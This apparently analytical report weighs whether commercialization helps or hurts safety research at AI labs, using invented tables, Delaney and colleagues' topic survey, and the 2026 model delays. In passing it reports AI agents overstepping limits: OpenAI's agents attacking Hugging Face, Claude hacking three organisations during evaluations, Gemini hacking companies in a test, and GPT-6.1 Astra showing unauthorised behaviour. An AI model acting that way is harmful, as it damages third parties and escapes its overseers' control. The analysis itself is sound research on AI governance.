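| After a responsibility team leaves, with 15 out of 20 | 31 | 320 | 9.7% |

When Brain joins, the laboratory's safety output rises by 60% and its safety share falls by almost half, although nobody has started or stopped a project. The later moves raise the share to 13.5% and then lower it to about where it started.

Counting the same teams in every year removes the false changes. If the count always includes DeepMind, Brain and Responsible AI, and keeps the responsibility team after it leaves, the result is 46 safety papers out of 340 each year. For the real laboratory, this requires going back to Brain's and Google Research's papers from before 2023 and identifying which authors' teams later joined DeepMind.

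### What the merger can test

Even a perfect count couldn't isolate the merger's effect, because Google merged the two groups largely in response to the race that ChatGPT had started. Without the merger, DeepMind would still have faced that race, and its researchers would still have had more capable models to study and a fast-growing field around them.

The natural comparison for DeepMind would be a similar laboratory that kept its distance from products. Meta's research unit, FAIR, was also a long-term laboratory inside a large technology company, but it came under the same kind of pressure as DeepMind. ChatGPT surprised Meta too, according to the CNBC report, and Meta put its chief product officer in charge of FAIR in 2024. Former employees say that the company's product group then took computing power and staff from the unit.

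Google Research is a closer comparison because its Responsible AI teams stayed outside the merger but faced the same competition under the same parent company. Google moved those teams into DeepMind a year later, so they could serve as a comparison group for only about as long as a paper often takes to go from idea to publication. The teams also mostly studied harms from existing systems, and commercial pressure may affect that research differently.

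The evidence supports a narrower claim, that DeepMind's AGI safety team grew during the first 16 months after DeepMind took charge of Google's main AI models. This claim needs no comparison case, because it says only that the two things happened together. It counts against any theory that product work quickly takes people away from safety research.

The claim relies on the team's own figures and covers only that team up to August 2024. It is also about the team's size rather than its share of the laboratory's staff. That share probably fell in April 2023, even as the team grew, because the merger immediately enlarged the laboratory.

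### Following people

Tracking named researchers would avoid the break in the records, because they can still be followed after their team changes its name. The study would start with everyone at DeepMind or Brain who wrote a safety paper in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced many of them. It would then record each person's employer, team and research topics every year.

| Invented group of 40 DeepMind safety researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
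|---|---|---|
| Safety research at the laboratory | 40 | 24 |
| Product work on Gemini | 0 | 6 |
| Safety research somewhere else | 0 | 7 |
| Other work | 0 | 3 |

A list of departures and transfers would show that the laboratory had lost 16 of its 40 safety researchers. But only the six who went to work on Gemini fit the claim that the product drew people away from safety, and seven others are still doing safety research. A real person who would belong with those seven is Geoffrey Irving, who went from DeepMind to the British government's AI Safety Institute (UKTN, 2024).

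The study would also need to track researchers in other fields. Losing six of 40 safety researchers to Gemini, or 15%, would be normal for the laboratory if 15% of DeepMind's robotics researchers also moved there in the same years, but unusually high if only 3% did. Tracking Brain's researchers in the same way would show whether people from the more product-minded group were more likely to switch.

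New recruits would need a separate list for each year, since most of the safety team's growth after 2023 may have come from people who were at neither laboratory in 2022. Public records alone would not distinguish a researcher who has moved to work on Gemini from one whose safety papers are held up in Google's review process, because both stop publishing. Telling them apart would require Google's own team lists.

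## Arguments that commercialization strengthens or weakens safety research

The available counts can't isolate the effect of commercialization, so much of the debate relies on reasoning about companies' incentives. Products may crowd out safety research, or revenue may pay for more of it. Commercial incentives may also determine which subjects companies study, and a company that slows down for safety may lose ground to competitors. Each argument leads to predictions about papers, staff and compute, and the events of 2026 offer a partial test.

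### Crowding out

The argument that products crowd out safety research has four steps:

1. Safety research and product work need some of the same people and chips.
2. A company can't quickly get more of either.
3. As sales grow, those people and chips earn more when they work on products.
4. Managers therefore give more of them to products, and safety research gets less than it otherwise would.

Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for researchers, money and compute, which supports the first step of the argument. It also took people from its model-building teams when it wanted more safety staff in 2026, so at least some employees can do either job.

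The second step is weaker because a company with growing sales can rent more chips and hire more researchers, so safety research can expand even as its share of the company's resources shrinks. A critic can reply that higher revenue doesn't quickly increase the small number of people with ten years' experience in alignment, or the attention a chief executive can give to safety.

Managers also don't always favour products over safety research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first few dozen people Anthropic moved to safety projects in 2026 went there indefinitely.

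If commercialization mainly crowds out safety research, safety's share of research staff and compute should fall as revenue rises, and fall furthest before a big launch or when chips are scarcest. Research that needs large experiments should decline more than theoretical work. The total number of safety papers could still rise. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute fits this pattern, although the attempt to fire Altman may explain part of the shortage.

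### Funding and access

The opposite argument is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, and only a company with customers can afford to build them. In his September essay, Amodei says that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

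The comparison with bacteria goes too far, because the method of training on human preferences began with simulated robots and later worked on language models. But the argument is strong for research that needs a capable model, such as testing whether the model hides its intentions from its developer.

Even then, safety researchers don't have to work for the company that sells the model. Anthropic and OpenAI could let outsiders study their models, and both have promised embedded evaluators much of the access that employees have. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators aren't getting everything they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. That makes researchers inside the companies harder to replace, but commercial secrecy is one reason outsiders can't do the work.

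Extra revenue probably matters less to safety research once a company is rich. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left before its share sale. It needs much of that money for its compute commitments. But by the earlier estimate, doubling its safety compute would cost about another $710 million a year, which is less than 1% of its cash. A shortage of money therefore can't explain why the safety budget isn't larger, although a shortage of chips might.

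The money from commercialization also pays for more capable models. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Safety research could therefore grow and still become less adequate for the risks these models pose.

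If the funding argument is right, safety papers, staff and compute will rise with revenue, mainly in research on the newest models, and companies will cut them if revenue falls. Safety's share of the total could still rise or fall.

### Selection by usefulness, reputation and law

Companies may fund the safety research that helps their business and neglect the rest. Delaney and colleagues considered this possibility by asking how each category of research would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. The table summarizes their reasoning for ten of the eleven categories.

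| Subject | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Large gain, because models follow requests better |
| Interpretability | Little effect on customers, but attracts researchers | Could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or hasten such rules | Indirect but possibly large |
| Robustness | Fewer embarrassing failures | Helps prove reliability, for example in surgical robots | Opens up high-stakes markets |
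| Safety evaluations | Supports claims that a model is safe | Helps satisfy regulators and shape their tests | Some lessons improve models |
| Power-seeking | Small benefit for now | Hard to regulate directly, though accidents bring liability | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | More trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | Fewer false answers |
| Unlearning | Fewer leaks of personal information | Helps with privacy law and safety cases | Little direct gain |
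| Safety by design | Little public attention | Too speculative to require | Little gain soon, and perhaps less capable models |
| Model organisms | Could alarm the public | Could prompt new rules or expose the company to liability | Little gain |
| Interacting AI systems | Hard to tell whose system is to blame | Hard to assign responsibility | Agents that cooperate better |

Companies have a particular reason to avoid research on model organisms, because a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study may discover a danger in its own products, and a court might later find it negligent for having known. Power-seeking research has a different problem, because the abilities that make power-seeking dangerous are also ones that customers want. A customer who wants an agent to run a supply chain, for example, wants it to plan and pursue a goal persistently.

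Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design, model organisms and interacting AI systems. Only three of the 80 papers they reviewed covered these subjects. But they chose the subjects partly because so few papers covered them, so the low count can't confirm their prediction. It has to be tested against what the companies did next.

The results so far are mixed. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling untrusted models, but they did not list the subject as neglected, and Google DeepMind has since published a plan for it. On the other hand, Anthropic has released a model organism for outsiders to study, despite the weak incentives. The count of zero papers on interacting AI systems was misleading from the start, because the search did not cover papers by a DeepMind team working on game theory and multiple agents.

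Companies can also favour some kinds of research over others within a subject. A company has good reasons to develop tests for dangerous abilities, but also a reason to prefer tests its models will pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that outside evaluators may be tempted to prefer such tests too if companies choose whom to hire. They also expect research on human feedback to focus more on methods that are ready to use than on speculative ones such as debate.

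Explanations based on incentives also omit what a company's leaders and staff believe. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, roughly two-thirds, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. They left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how they would affect which topics companies research, and because companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose.

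Anthropic's ownership gives its leaders some protection from that pressure. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, and a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to abandon unprofitable safety research. But the founders could abandon it themselves, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

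If commercial incentives strongly influence which safety research companies do, safety papers will cluster in commercially useful subjects, new safety staff will join teams close to products, and much of the safety compute will go to filters and monitoring. Universities and nonprofits will do most of the research on the subjects companies neglect. Companies have measurably shifted toward testing models before release, which fits this pattern but could also reflect sincere worry about catastrophic risks.

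### Competition

While a company takes time for safety measures, its rivals can catch up. An invented example shows why two companies might both refuse to delay a model even if each would prefer that both wait. The numbers are one company's gains, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 8 | 3 |
| Company goes ahead | 10 | 5 |

The company gets two more points by going ahead than by delaying, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both go ahead and each gets 5 points, although each would have gotten 8 if both had delayed.

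Amodei accepts that this race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that companies can also race to the top. In his November essay, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If delaying earned a company three extra points in the table through recruits, customers or reputation, it would do better to delay whatever its rival did. Delaying would earn it 11 points, compared with 10 for going ahead, if its rival delayed, and 6 compared with 5 if its rival went ahead.

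OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators is an example of the race to the top working. But recruits and customers can reward only the practices they know about, so the race may do more for public commitments than for unpublished research. Amodei also concedes that a company does the most to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, which makes speeding up the field a bad trade even if other companies copy those standards.

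If the competition argument is right, companies will delay models mostly when they have a comfortable lead or expect their rivals to delay too. When a rival pulls ahead, safety compute should fall and safety staff should move from long projects to tests needed for the next release. Papers on long-term questions should become rarer after the usual publication lag.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the change to competitive pressure.

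The new condition is close to what the competition argument predicts. A company with an eight-month lead can pause for two months and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead can't. The revision is weaker evidence about research, because Anthropic can change a promise without reassigning any researchers. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports under the new version, and preparing them takes research.

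Still, the old pledge had given Anthropic a commercial reason to fund safety research. If the company couldn't build its next model without safeguards, it had to develop them to grow. Dropping the pledge weakened that reason, even if it left the safety budget unchanged.

Around the time of the revision, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wouldn't allow its technology in autonomous weapons. Voss reports that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not about safety research, but Anthropic risked business for one principle while loosening its commitment to another.

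### The delays of 2026

Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs. Anthropic had also delayed Mythos earlier in 2026.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Mythos | Its ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | The cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face |
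| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |

OpenAI's two delays look mainly like reactions to problems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The August delay was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August.

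Anthropic's training delay is harder to classify. Amodei says no incident prompted it. But in September he had cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, and written that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. KTVU also reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Incidents seem to have persuaded Amodei that the industry should slow down, even if no incident determined the timing of Anthropic's delay.

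But incidents alone don't explain which companies slowed down. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although it initially restricted access to the first. Pressure from employees may explain part of the difference. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor, so even a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to listen to them.

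Whether Anthropic lost much by being cautious is also disputed. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as saying that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's November announcement of a delay to pre-training. Nobody outside Anthropic can check when it originally planned to start, and the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk that might cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example for other companies to follow.

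Both descriptions can be true, since a delay can reduce sales and improve a company's reputation. The October disclosure also makes the claim of a delay more credible, because Anthropic is legally liable for its prospectus. The disclosure rules out the theory that Anthropic invented the delay after the listing to please its new shareholders.

The share price is poor evidence either way. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the delay. The companies' promises to slow down worried some startup customers, judging by the headline of Hornstein's report for The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

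On balance, the delays show that companies reacted to incidents and, at least in Anthropic's case, accepted some commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that safety research grew. When a company postpones a training run, it can use the freed chips for safety experiments, customers or other capability research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. That may cost it sales, but its researchers can still use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

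For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every company. The wait Anthropic accepts on its own is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long, which is what we would expect if the competition argument is right. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so the company may lengthen it.

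### How the arguments fit together

Most of these arguments are compatible because they concern different measures. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows 20-fold as it commercializes.

| Invented laboratory | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Safety compute | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Safety's share of the total | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Safety compute on commercially useful subjects | 6 | 72 | 12 |
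| Safety compute on other subjects | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Funding increased safety research eightfold, crowding out cut its share by more than half, and selection reduced the other subjects from 40% of safety compute to 10%. Those subjects still received twice as much compute as before. If the laboratory would have given safety 6% of its compute without rivals, competition also reduced safety compute by 40 units, although it still rose overall.

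The arguments conflict only in their stronger forms, and even then both sides can accept every number in the table. They disagree about how much safety research would have received without commercialization. Someone who thinks products reduced the laboratory's safety research must believe it would have received more than 80 units, while a defender of the funding argument must believe it would have received fewer.

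### Observations that would separate them

Records from inside the companies could show which effect is strongest.

| Observation | Argument it would support |
|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute falls before each launch and recovers afterwards | Crowding out |
| A company cuts its safety budget after a fall in revenue | Funding |
| A company gives safety more chips after a fall in demand | Crowding out |
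| A new law makes companies liable for failures between interacting AI systems, and their research on the subject jumps | Selection |
| Companies delay models when they are ahead but not when they are behind | Competition |
| Companies wait longer, and do more safety research, once a law makes their rivals wait too | Competition |

No single observation would be conclusive. A company might cut safety research after a bad quarter because it had less money, or because it wanted to catch up with a rival. Comparing several companies would help, since revenue may fall at one and rise at another while both face the same competition.

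Anthropic's 14-day rule allows a more precise test, because it lets safety researchers use a new model before capability researchers can. If safety experiments surge during those 14 days and drop afterward, capability work was probably crowding them out. Someone would have to check the records of those experiments, because the rule also gives employees a reason to label capability work as safety research.

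The postponed training run could be another test of the competition argument in January. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so even though a competitor has moved ahead by then, that argument will look weaker. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether it had finished the safety and security work.
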